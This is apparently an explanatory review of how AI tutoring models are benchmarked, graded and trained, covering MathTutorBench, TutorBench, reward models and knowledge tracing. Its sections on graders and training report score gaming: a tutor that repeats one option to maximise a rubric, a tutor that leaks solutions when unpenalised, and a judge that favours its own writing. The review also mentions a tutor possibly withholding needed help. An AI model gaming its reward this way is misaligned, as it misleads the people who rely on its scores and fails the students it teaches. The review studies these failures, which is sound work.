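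Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise and pedagogy form a trade-off, but I think the table shows only that solving ability is a poor predictor of reply quality. Across all eight models, problem solving and short-dialogue scaffolding are almost uncorrelated (about −0.06), and LearnLM was the best solver and tied for the best scaffolding score. The best evidence for a trade-off is SocraticLM, which was made by further training Qwen2.5-Math on tutoring data. After that training, the scaffolding score rose from 0.06 to 0.39, but problem solving fell from 0.88 to 0.73, and the score for judging whether a student's solution is correct fell from 0.43 to 0.05.

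The general models did worse on longer dialogues. Scaffolding win rates fell by 14 to 19 points for the three Llama models and by 4 points for GPT-4o, or 12 with the detailed instructions. LearnLM's held steady. Macina and colleagues suggest that simple questioning stops being enough later in a conversation, which seems plausible. But the win rate is relative to the human teachers' replies, so it would also fall if the teachers wrote better replies later on, when they knew more about the student.

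These models all date from 2024 or early 2025. The project's leaderboard page, *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors*, still listed only the same eight in March 2026. Newer results come from researchers who train their own tutors. *Sherpa* (2026) raised its model's average over the four teacher-response scores from 52.5% to 79.2%. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniEdu*, report a scaffolding win rate of 78.7% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Their training data include sets named after MathTutor and TutorBench, though they say they removed every example that overlapped with the test items.

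Before training, the model in *Sherpa* won 33.1% of the short dialogues with the simple prompt and 74.0% with the prompt that listed good tutoring behaviours. So a low scaffolding score can mean that a model doesn't tutor unless the prompt explains how, which a developer can fix with a few lines of text.

### TutorBench

MathTutorBench covers school mathematics only. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, covers six subjects (biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science) at high-school and Advanced Placement level. It contains 1,490 prompts, 828 of which include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work.

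The prompts fall into three tasks. In adaptive explanation, a student asks a follow-up question after an explanation, and the model has to address that student's confusion. In assessment and feedback, the model gets a student's wrong solution and has to find and explain the errors. In active learning support, a student is stuck partway through a problem, and the model has to give a hint without finishing it. Subject experts wrote the opening questions and the scoring criteria. The later messages are less authentic because a language model helped draft them before experts edited them, as Siegel (2025) explains in an article also called *TutorBench*.

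Each prompt has its own rubric of 3 to 39 pass/fail criteria, which an AI judge applies. A critical criterion is worth 5 points and an ordinary one 1 point, and some serious faults cost 5. The score is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights).

A rubric for the girl's problem might give 5 points for pointing to the ones column, 5 for leaving her a step to do and 1 for praising something she did right, and subtract 5 for stating that the answer is 35. A reply can earn at most 11 points. The telling reply gets 5 − 5 = 0 points, or 0%. The checking reply gets 5 + 1 = 6 points, or 55%.

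Srinivasa and colleagues found that no model reached 56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.65%, GPT-5 55.33% and GPT-4o 36.12%. Models scored lowest on adaptive explanation, averaging 47%, compared with 52% on feedback and 54% on hints. They met 53% of the criteria about spotting a student's wrong steps but only 33% of those about giving examples or analogies.

These percentages don't measure the share of tutoring that models get right. Srinivasa and colleagues ran five leading models on every candidate prompt and kept only the prompts on which at least three scored below 50%, so the benchmark was bound to look difficult in 2025. Differences between models and between tasks are more informative than the overall scores.

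Muse Spark now leads Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.55%, but most other newer models have made no progress. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 56.62%, about one point above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored between 53% and 54%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest score on the MMLU-Pro exam in early 2026, scored 52.99%, less than its predecessor. The leaderboard does not yet include models from late 2026, but it shows that scores for tutoring replies can change little during a year of large gains on exams.

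The scoring may explain some of this. Most criteria add points, so a long reply that touches on everything has an advantage over a short one, even though the short one may be better for a nine-year-old stuck on one column.

### LearnLM, KMP-Bench and other kinds of help

LearnLM is Google's adaptation of its Gemini models for teaching. Its developers hold that no single approach is best at every turn, so they train the model to follow instructions about how to teach in a given setting. Their 2024 evaluation report contains the list of good tutoring behaviours that MathTutorBench uses as its detailed prompt. According to *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the LearnLM evaluations rate replies on qualities such as managing how much the student has to take in, responding to emotion and planning ahead. Maurya and colleagues note that LearnLM's developers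 also called for common measures for comparing tutors.

Outside tests give a mixed picture of LearnLM. It was the most consistent model on MathTutorBench, and it was also tested on KMP-Bench. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced KMP-Bench to cover more than error correction, since a tutor also clears up confusion, asks follow-up questions and sets practice problems. Shi and colleagues used language models to write 4,600 tutoring dialogues around checked problems from kindergarten to grade 8, and people reviewed the plan for each dialogue. The researchers then cut each dialogue at a tutor's turn.

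The model under test is given the teaching principle its reply should follow: challenge, explanation, modelling (showing how to do something), practice, questioning or feedback. An AI judge compares the reply with the original tutor turn and records a win, a tie or a loss on four general criteria and three more for each principle involved. The score is a win rate, as in MathTutorBench, but here a language model wrote the original tutor turn.

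On KMP-Bench's dialogues, DeepSeek-V3 scored 73.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72.5 and GPT-4o 48.2. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored 58.3 and its maths-tuned version 30.8, which is consistent with the MathTutorBench result. KMP-Bench also tests separate skills, such as correcting a faulty solution. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this correctly 96.7% of the time but scored 41.1 on the dialogues.

LearnLM-2.0-Flash scored 58.6 on the dialogues, 17 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash. It did much better on challenge, questioning, practice and feedback but worse on explanation (42.7 against 49.9) and modelling (24.9 against 34.2). Training a model to ask questions and give hints may make it less likely to show a student how something works, even when instructed to.

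*TutorCaseBench* (2026) extends the design to students whom most benchmarks leave out, turning published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties into 923 dialogues. The best of 11 models satisfied a criterion in 55.8% of the cases where it had to write the reply itself. Models did better when they could choose a suitable strategy from a list, as one would expect from Lelièvre and colleagues' work on multiple-choice teaching exams.

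### After the reply

All these scores stop when the model's message ends, and the girl has not yet read it.

A student may not do what a tutor's message invites her to do. Neagu and colleagues examined 9,490 chats from nine collections and scored both how much the tutor scaffolded and how far the student took up the help. Four collections, including the MathTutorBench dialogues, came from research on tutoring, and in these the students mostly went along with the tutor. The other five recorded real students using chatbots, and those students often skipped the tutor's question, changed the subject or asked for the answer. In one chat the tutor gave hints for several turns until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. Neagu and colleagues point out that skipping a hint isn't always bad, since a student may have a different and reasonable goal. In either case the tutor needs a way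 to respond, and a test that scores a single message doesn't measure whether it has one.

A good reply can also fail. Suppose the girl adds 45 and 17, gets 62, and decides she must have added wrongly. The checking reply deserved its score, but the tutor has to notice that it didn't work and switch to the sticks of ten. A tutor that would repeat the adding check gets the same score as one that would change its approach.

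TutorBench's design can count against a tutor that waits for the student to respond. Study mode, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for learning, scored 46.94%, more than eight points below plain GPT-5. Srinivasa and colleagues found that study mode often gives part of an answer and ends with a question to the student, so it meets fewer criteria in that one message. They exclude it from their main ranking for this reason. They also found that its complete replies were shorter and covered fewer criteria, and that in one case it called a faulty solution solid. The score does not separate these weaknesses from study mode's habit of waiting for the student, which most teachers would welcome.

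Withholding the answer is harder over several turns than in one. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring with images, GPT-5's diagnosis score rose slightly between the second and third turns, from 0.87 to 0.91. Over the same turns, its score for not running ahead to the solution fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and it fell to zero when students pressed for a deeper explanation. This case study covers only one model, but scoring a single reply could not have shown the decline.

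Judging whether a tutor withdraws help as the student improves takes longer still, because someone has to watch it over several problems. The same hint might be right on the girl's first problem and unnecessary on her fifth. KMP-Bench dialogues are long enough to include practice problems, but a language model wrote the student's lines beforehand, so they stay the same whatever the tutor says. For the same reason, none of these benchmarks can test whether she can solve 304 − 126 alone.

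*TutorMoments* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, argues that most tutoring benchmarks reward one fixed behaviour, such as never giving away the answer, whether or not it suits the student at that moment. This objection applies even to scoring a single message. MRBench counts revealing the answer as a fault in every dialogue. Maurya and colleagues justify this by noting that most of their dialogues stop early in the student's attempt, which is reasonable for those dialogues. But after three failed hints, showing the student a worked example might be best.

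### A filter before studies with people

The designers acknowledge most of these limits. Maurya and colleagues write that labelling single turns restricts what they can say about learning, which usually shows only after a conversation ends. Srinivasa and colleagues list the lack of dynamic, multi-turn exchanges among TutorBench's limitations. Macina and colleagues offer MathTutorBench as a quick way to decide which models deserve a study that measures learning, not as a replacement for such studies.

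A fixed set of dialogues with an automatic grader runs in hours, and anyone can repeat it. A trial with students takes months and raises questions of ethics and privacy. A panel of expert raters is faster than a trial, but it has to meet again to rate each new model. Fixed dialogues also present every model with the same student at the same point in a conversation, which isn't possible in a classroom.

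Scoring tutor replies works well as a filter for clearly unsuitable models. A trial with children isn't needed to reject a tutor that answers most mistakes with a full solution, as Qwen2.5-Math seems to. Nor is one needed to reject Microsoft's small model Phi-3, whose replies followed logically from the student's message in only 40% of the MRBench dialogues.

Using these scores to choose among good models is riskier. Study mode scored lower than plain GPT-5 on TutorBench, partly because it stops to let the student answer, so a developer who kept only the higher scorer would have dropped it. TutorBench has no data on whether students learn more from one than the other. The MRBench, MathTutorBench, TutorBench and KMP-Bench papers all check their scores against the judgment of human annotators or expert teachers, but none checks them against what students learned. So we don't know how often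 choosing by score rejects a better tutor.

The filter also becomes less effective once developers optimize models for it. Macina and colleagues warn that models could learn to exploit the reward model and end up tutoring worse.

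## Graders, and training on their scores

A model can exploit a grader only where the grader's scores don't match the quality of the teaching. How often that happens depends partly on the kind of grader. Tutoring benchmarks use trained human raters, AI judges and reward models.

### How the graders work

Human raters read a dialogue and a tutor's reply, then judge the reply against written definitions. For the BEA 2025 competition, Kochmar and colleagues labelled each reply "yes", "to some extent" or "no" on each dimension. Six organisers labelled the same 83 replies and settled their disagreements before labelling the rest. Researchers usually measure other graders against labels like these, but people have to label each new model's replies separately.

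An AI judge needs no training of its own, only a prompt with the criteria. TutorBench's judge, for instance, is Claude Sonnet 4.

A reward model gives each reply a single number. Macina and colleagues made theirs from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. To build training pairs from the MRBench replies, they counted how many of the wanted labels each one had and treated the reply with more of them as the better one. By that count, the checking reply to the girl's 45 ("Now add 45 and 17") has six of the eight wanted labels and the telling reply ("The answer is 35") has five, so the checking reply wins the pair. Training then minimises

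loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m),

where r is the model's score for a reply, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m is an optional margin that can reflect the difference in label counts. With m at zero, the loss is 0.69 when the two replies score the same and 0.13 when the better one is two points ahead. Nothing in these pairs records which reply helped the student. The reward model learns to predict what the labels favour.

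### How often graders agree with experts

Trained raters agree fairly well when the questions are specific. The four MRBench annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65 and the six BEA organisers reached 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The best programs in the BEA competition were good at spotting clear failures and poor at judging the cases in between. About 74% of the test replies had the label "yes" for mistake identification, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an accuracy of 74%, but a macro F1 of only 28 because it would miss the other two labels. The highest accuracy was 88% and the highest macro F1 was 72. When Kochmar and colleagues merged "yes" with "to some extent", the best macro F1 rose to 92. The checking reply hints at a mistake without stating one, so it would probably get "to some extent" and is the kind of reply that these programs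 often mislabel.

A larger training set didn't remove this weakness in FATE, a small grader built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Al Hannan, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation*, had only the competition's 300 labelled dialogues, so they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write 1,350 more, each with three good, three average and three poor tutor replies. With the extra data, FATE's macro F1 for mistake identification rose from 84 to 96 with the two labels merged, but only from 62 to 69 with all three kept apart. FATE marked 65% of the "to some extent" replies as "yes", up from 50%. Its three-label score for actionability fell from 58 to 55.

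Al Hannan and colleagues do not describe the replies they tested FATE on. If Claude wrote some of them, part of the gain is agreement with Claude, not with teachers. They then used FATE to grade four commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 82.9%, followed by ChatGPT 5.5 Instant (80.8%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (80.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.0%). FATE gets about 70% of three-way actionability labels right, so a buyer can conclude very little from differences of two or three points between the leaders.

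The results for AI judges are mixed. Srinivasa and colleagues report that TutorBench's judge agreed with human experts at an average rate of 0.78, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.75. These rates are not corrected for chance, and two graders guessing at random on pass/fail questions would often agree. On the critical criteria, the judge's F1 against the experts' majority vote was 0.82, and the best single expert's was 0.91. The real gap may be smaller, because an expert whose own vote counts toward the majority has a built-in advantage.

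Other judges did worse. Maurya and colleagues found that labels from two open models, Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, correlated weakly at best with the human labels in MRBench. Macina and colleagues gave several prompted judges 482 pairs of novice and expert replies from the Bridge collection, and every judge picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 is a stronger model than any of these. TutorBench's criteria are also much narrower, and it is easier to decide whether a reply points to the ones column than whether it is good teaching.

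Macina and colleagues' own reward model chose the expert's version 84% of the time. Reward models trained on preferences about ordinary chat did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that a good tutoring reply differs from a good chat reply. But the 84% comes from a fairly easy comparison. The novices tended to give answers away while the experts asked or hinted, and the training pairs had taught the reward model to penalise giving answers away. The test doesn't show whether the model can choose between two sensible replies, such as the adding check and the sticks of ten.

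People may not agree on that choice either. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) asked two university students to give overall scores to tutor replies at 50 points in MathDial dialogues, where a language model had played the student. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.15. When they ranked the replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, their agreement was 0.06, where 0 means no relation. GPT-4o's scores matched the graders' somewhat better (0.27 on average) than the graders' matched each other. GPT-4o also scored its own replies slightly higher on average than a competing tutor's (9.40 against 9.37), while the graders scored the competitor's higher (8.55 against 8.07). Scarlatos and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own writing.

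### A tutor trained on a score

Even a grader that describes existing tutors well can be a bad training target. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested this with a score that measures how well teaching choices fit the learner.

Each case in the study is a short story about a learner that implies five conditions: what the learner knows; how far along they are; whether they work alone, in a group or under guidance; how demanding the goal is; and the type of subject. The tutor plans five activities. For each activity, it answers five questions, choosing one of four options for each. The questions cover the difficulty of the content, the kind of task, the kind of support, how the learner takes part and the approach to the subject. That makes 25 choices, each with a short description.

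Tables based on learning theory give each option a value from −1 to +1 under each condition. The girl who writes 45 counts as "misinformed", and with a tutor beside her she is working under guidance. For the support question, coaching is worth +1.0 for a misinformed learner and +0.5 under guidance, so it scores 0.75, the average of the two. Directive guidance scores 0, and leaving her to work independently scores −0.5. The plan's score is the average over all 25 choices, and the descriptions don't affect it.

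Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz first scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,000 cases, where it averaged +0.29. They couldn't retrain Gemini because Google doesn't release its weights, so they used an open model, Qwen3-32B, instead. They trained it on 589 cases, each paired with an example answer that always chose the highest-scoring option.

Thirty-one educators, all with education degrees and enrolled in a graduate programme on AI and education, then rated plans from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the learner. They did this in two rounds several weeks apart. In the second round, the retrained model's plans replaced Gemini's in the 30 cases where Gemini had scored lowest, while eight high-scoring cases stayed the same. The educators didn't know about the score or that anything had changed.

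| Cases | Score, round one | Score, round two | Educators' rating, round one | Educators' rating, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cases with retrained plans | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unaltered cases | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The retrained plans scored much higher, but the educators liked them much less, rating them lower on the overall question and on all five specific ones. Ratings of the unaltered cases didn't fall, so the drop can't be due to raters becoming tired or stricter.

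The first round already showed a problem with the score. The educators rated the worst-scoring and best-scoring plans about equally, and 90% of all their ratings were a 4 or a 5. The raters agreed no more often than chance would predict, probably because nearly every plan looked good to them. Once the set included some clearly bad plans, agreement rose to 0.27, which is still low. A study that shows raters only competent plans may therefore reveal little about whether a score matches their judgment.

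### Why repetition wins

The retrained model's plans chose the same option in all five activities on every question, and they did so in every case that Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz tested, including 200 that the model had not trained on. This follows from how the score adds up. Suppose three possible activities for the girl are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1:

- Repeating the best activity five times scores (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 5 = 0.6.
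- A varied plan scores (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 2.1 ÷ 5 = 0.42.

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no plan scores higher than one that repeats the highest-scoring activity. Better values in the tables wouldn't change this, because some activity would still score highest or tie for highest. The score is also calculated as if the first four activities taught the girl nothing and she were just as misinformed in the fifth.

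Two people coded a sample of the educators' written comments and found the repetition mentioned in 19% to 25% of the complaints about retrained plans, and in at most 3% of the complaints about the original ones. Educators who mentioned it gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who didn't.

The model also stopped adapting to different learners on one question, assigning "iterative practice" as the kind of task to all 200 new learners. The score for that question fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall score, which was supposed to measure adaptation, rose from 0.30 to 0.42 because of gains on the other four. One likely reason the model stopped adapting is that the right task depends partly on how far along the learner is, and neither the models nor a simple text classifier could work that out from the stories.

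Letting the learner change fixes only part of the problem. Once the girl understands the exchange of a ten, the tables give complementary support a higher score (0.75) than coaching (0.5), so repeating one option no longer wins. But when Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz rescored the plans with learners who progressed from activity to activity, the retrained plans' lead shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 without reversing, and the new scores tracked the educators' ratings no better than the old ones. Training that corrected only one question at a time kept the plans varied, but it achieved at most about a third of the gain in score.

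The study has several weaknesses. The retrained model's descriptions came almost word for word from 100 stock phrases that the researchers had used in the training examples. They were shorter than Gemini's and hardly mentioned the learner, so the ratings may have fallen partly because the writing was generic. Before retraining, Qwen3-32B's plans closely matched Gemini's in score and variety, so the change of model is unlikely to explain the fall, but no educator rated those plans to check. The 30 rated cases were also among the training cases.

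The training examples repeated one option throughout, so the model could hardly have learned anything else. The study is therefore strong evidence about what a perfect-scoring answer looks like, but weaker evidence about how soon ordinary training would produce one. Benchmark designers could easily publish the highest-scoring answer, as Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend, so that anyone can see whether it is absurd.

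They also suggest that the rubrics researchers use to train tutors share the flaw. This is plausible for a score that averages separate judgments about one fixed learner, but it applies less directly to a live dialogue, where the student's replies change the situation at every turn, or to a judge that reads the whole conversation.

### Training on what a student does next

Some researchers train AI tutors on how students do after the tutoring. Training with real students would be too slow, and there are too few of them, so the researchers simulate students with a language model. How closely the simulated students resemble children is a separate problem.

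The simplest signal is whether the student can solve the problem after the lesson. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used it to train a 7-billion-parameter tutor through whole conversations about maths problems. After each conversation the tutor received the reward

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) · λ.

Here r_sol is the share of the student's attempts that are right after the dialogue, and r_ped is 1 if every AI judge accepts the conversation as good tutoring and 0 otherwise. The judges check whether the tutor gives away the answer and whether it is helpful. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a rejected conversation. If the student gets 75% of attempts right and λ is 0.75, an accepted conversation scores 0.75 and a rejected one scores 0.

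| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leak the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between student success and good teaching, but a λ of 0.5 cut leakage by 64 points while lowering student success by only about five. Raising λ didn't always reduce leakage, since the tutor trained with λ = 1 leaked more often than the one trained with λ = 0.75.

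LearnLM hardly ever gave away answers, but its simulated student hardly improved. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM is too strict about withholding answers from students who need direct help. The simulated student may also have been bad at using hints.

The solve rate is weaker evidence of learning than it seems, because the student answers the same problem that the tutor has just discussed and can still see the conversation. For the girl, this would be like answering 52 − 17 again with the chat on her desk, whereas a test of learning would give her a new problem, such as 304 − 126, without the chat. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of transfer would be the proper measure.

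Scarlatos and colleagues used a more immediate signal, the chance that the student's next reply is correct. They estimated it with a knowledge-tracing model that gives a correct reply a higher probability than an incorrect one about 76% of the time. Each candidate message from the tutor then received the score

s = λ · y + (1 − λ) · r,

where y is that chance and r is GPT-4o's overall rating of the message as teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They paired messages whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer the better one.

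With λ at 0.5, the trained tutor's messages had a predicted success rate of 65%, against 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. In the problem for one dialogue, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student has counted the $60 of sales from a dozen as profit. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total. The trained tutor asked, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?" GPT-4o, as the judge, gave both messages 10 out of 10, but the predicted chance of a correct reply was 0.59 after its own message and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. The messages' combined scores are therefore 0.795 and 0.92, far enough apart to count as a training pair.

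Smaller questions are often good tutoring, and Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the trained tutor's questions were more than simple arithmetic. But the easiest way to get a correct reply is to ask something the student already knows. The girl would answer "What is 12 − 7?" correctly without knowing where the 12 came from. GPT-4o's rating is meant to guard against this. As λ rose, predicted success generally went up and the rating generally went down. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students the most significant limitation of their work.

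*Sherpa* rewards only improvement, measured as the student's accuracy after the lesson minus accuracy before. Its safeguards are filters in the simulated student. One blocks any tutor message that contains the final answer. Another blocks messages that don't fit a hidden preference, such as a preference for explanations of why a step is valid or for comparisons of two methods. A blocked message never reaches the student model, and the tutor instead gets a scripted complaint, such as a request for a step-by-step plan.

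The simulated students solved 36% of the problems on their own, 48.6% after lessons with the untrained tutor and 69.0% after lessons with the trained one. Scores also rose with other student models, from 37.5% to 53.5% with a Llama student and from 14.3% to 21.7% with a Gemma student. When 96 high school teachers compared single replies from the tutor before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 79.6% of the judgments that weren't ties.

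Much of this depends on the hidden preferences. A tutor trained with students who had none reached only 52.0%, about the same as one trained with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' method (52.7%). The scripted complaints say fairly clearly what the student wants, and the students in the teachers' comparison also asked for a particular kind of help. So the training may mainly have taught the tutor to follow requests, which is useful but different from diagnosis. The girl is happy with her method and wouldn't complain. The tutor must have learned something else too, though, because a single accepted message from the trained tutor raised accuracy by 24.7 points, compared with 4.1 points for one from the untrained tutor.

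Extra penalties for messages that broke the filters' rules lowered the tutor's performance on MathTutorBench. At the larger penalty, its average for replies fell from 79.2% to 66.0%. This is some evidence for rewarding results over conduct, although the designers had already built their idea of good conduct into the student. As with Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor, the final test used the problem the lesson had just covered.

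The benchmark scores in *Sherpa* also show that a tutor can score well on its replies and still be poor at the skills behind them. The trained 8-billion-parameter tutor beat Google's much stronger Gemini 3.8 Flash on replies, 79.2% to 72.4%. But on the same benchmark, it found the first wrong step in a student's solution 30.3% of the time, down from 37.1% before training, while Gemini found it 80.3% of the time.

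## Records of learners' answers

The tutor trained in *Sherpa* usually couldn't identify the wrong step in one piece of work, but a tutor with that weakness might still find the error in a longer history of answers. If a learner's last thirty subtractions are on file, and she went wrong only where a column had the larger digit at the bottom, the mistaken rule she is following is fairly easy to spot. Researchers build and test learner models with collections of such records, gathered from real learners over months or years.

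### What the collections hold

Much of this research uses records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. *EdNet* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works. A student attempts a question from the Massachusetts state mathematics test for eighth grade. If the answer is wrong, the system leads the student through smaller questions that experts wrote for that problem, and the student can ask for help along the way. A row in the records typically identifies the student, the question and the skill it tests, and gives the result.

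EdNet comes from Santa, an app that people in South Korea use to prepare for the TOEIC English test. Its four versions are increasingly detailed. In the simplest, KT1, each row holds the time, the question's number, the option chosen and the seconds taken, for instance question q4353, option c, 67 seconds. KT2 adds changes of answer before the final one. KT3 also records learners reading explanations and watching lectures, and KT4 adds nearly everything else, including pausing the audio and paying for a course. In one KT3 example, a learner answers a question, looks at the explanation for under nine seconds and later spends about five minutes on a lecture.

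MOOCCubeX, which a group at Tsinghua University released in 2021, includes records of people watching videos, answering exercises and posting comments in online courses on the Chinese platform XuetangX.

| Collection | Learners | Records | What a record is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 4,217 | 346,860 | Mostly answers to maths questions |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 46,674 | 6,123,270 | The same |
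| ASSISTments 2015 | 19,917 | 708,631 | The same |
| EdNet-KT1 | 784,309 | 95,293,926 | An answer to an English question |
| EdNet-KT4 | 297,915 | 131,441,538 | Any action in the app |
| MOOCCubeX | about 3.3 million | about 296 million | An action on a course platform |

Choi and colleagues describe EdNet as 131 million interactions from 784,309 students, but the student count comes from the KT1 version and the interaction count from KT4. KT1 has about 122 answers per learner, while KT4 covers fewer learners and has about 441 actions for each.

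The ASSISTments and EdNet datasets are large, but according to Choi and colleagues, neither includes the text of its questions. A researcher can see that a learner chose option c on q4353 but not what option c was, even though the wrong option a learner chooses is often the best clue to what they misunderstand.

### A worked estimate

The classic version of knowledge tracing, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a learner either has or hasn't mastered each knowledge component. It keeps a probability of mastery for each one and updates it after every right or wrong answer. Suppose the component is exchanging a ten, and the model has these four numbers for it:

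- The chance that the girl has already mastered it is 0.40.
- The chance of a slip, a wrong answer despite mastery, is 0.1.
- The chance of a lucky guess, a right answer without mastery, is 0.2.
- The chance of learning it at each practice opportunity is 0.15.

If she answers correctly, she either knew how (0.40 × 0.9 = 0.36) or guessed (0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12). The probability of mastery becomes

0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75.

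The model then allows for the chance that she learned something from the problem:

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79.

If she answers wrongly, she either slipped (0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04) or didn't know how (0.60 × 0.8 = 0.48). The two steps are now

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08, and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.22.

The model uses the new estimate to predict her next answer. After a right answer, her chance of getting the next one right is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.75. After a wrong answer, that chance is 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.2 = 0.35.

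The value rises from 0.08 to 0.22 despite her mistake because the model assumes that every practice opportunity teaches a little. The basic model uses the same 0.15 whether the tutor brought out the sticks of ten, stated the answer or did nothing.

The estimate also depends on how the designers divided up the subject. A second right answer would take the girl from 0.79 to 0.95, a common threshold for mastery. If the system treats both 52 − 17 and 58 − 13 as "two-digit subtraction", she can reach that threshold by solving two problems like 58 − 13 with her faulty rule. Adak and colleagues point out more generally that wrong or overly coarse components produce estimates that are internally consistent but educationally wrong.

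### How researchers score the predictions

Nobody can observe mastery, so researchers score a tracing model on how well it predicts answers they have hidden from it. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. If a model gave 0.8 and 0.4 to two answers that were right, and 0.5 and 0.3 to two that were wrong, it ordered three of the four possible pairs correctly, and its AUC is 0.75.

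AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving all four leaves it at 0.75, but a tutor that stops teaching a skill once the prediction passes 0.6 would then keep everyone practising.

*Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos, Baker and Lan, 2024) reports that the best models score above 0.80 on some collections of ordinary question-and-answer records. Tracing knowledge in dialogues is harder because a conversation doesn't come as a list of marked answers.

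### Tracing knowledge from a conversation

Scarlatos and colleagues treat each tutor turn as a test question and each student turn as the answer. Given a whole dialogue, GPT-4o marks which student turns are correct and tags each tutor turn with standards from the Common Core, the school standards shared by many American states. A tracing model then predicts whether the next student turn will be correct.

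LLMKT is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It uses the conversation so far to estimate the student's mastery of each tagged standard, then averages the estimates to get the chance of a correct reply. In one collection, 59% of turns involve more than one standard, and in another 83% do, so older methods designed for one skill per question fit badly.

*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) compares LLMKT with a newer model. The two studies share one collection, MathDial. The other two collections contain real students' conversations, with Khanmigo in CoMTA and with human tutors on the maths platform Eedi in QATD2k. The scores below are AUC multiplied by 100.

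| Model | CoMTA, real students | MathDial, simulated students (first study) | QATD2k, real students | MathDial, simulated students (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 52.5 | 64.2 | not tested | not tested |
| DKT (neural network, no text) | 53.2 | 63.2 | 54.7 | 63.1 |
| simpleKT (neural network, no text) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| DKT-Sem (DKT with the text added) | 61.8 | 66.2 | not tested | not tested |
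| LLMKT | 65.8 | 76.7 | 64.9 | 76.0 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | not tested | not tested | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Models do much better when they are given the text of the dialogue. Those given only tags and marks did little better than guessing on CoMTA, which has just 623 marked turns for learning 164 standards. On MathDial, which is 21 times larger, the Bayesian method scored slightly higher than all five neural networks that were not given the text.

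The best scores come from MathDial, whose students are simulated by GPT-3.5. Given one right and one wrong reply from real students, the best models rank the right one as more likely to be correct about 65% of the time. The amount of training data can't fully explain the gap, since QATD2k, which uses real students, has 1,573 training dialogues and MathDial has 2,235. Simulated students may be easier to predict. Scarlatos and colleagues note that real students ask questions back, skip ahead to the final answer or request a different problem.

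The marks are imperfect. GPT-4o correctly marked the last student turn in 75.8% of CoMTA dialogues. On the dialogues that maths teachers also marked, it was right 83.3% of the time and the teachers 85.6%, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct turn. GPT-4o also marked each turn with access to the whole conversation, including later turns that a live tutor would not yet have.

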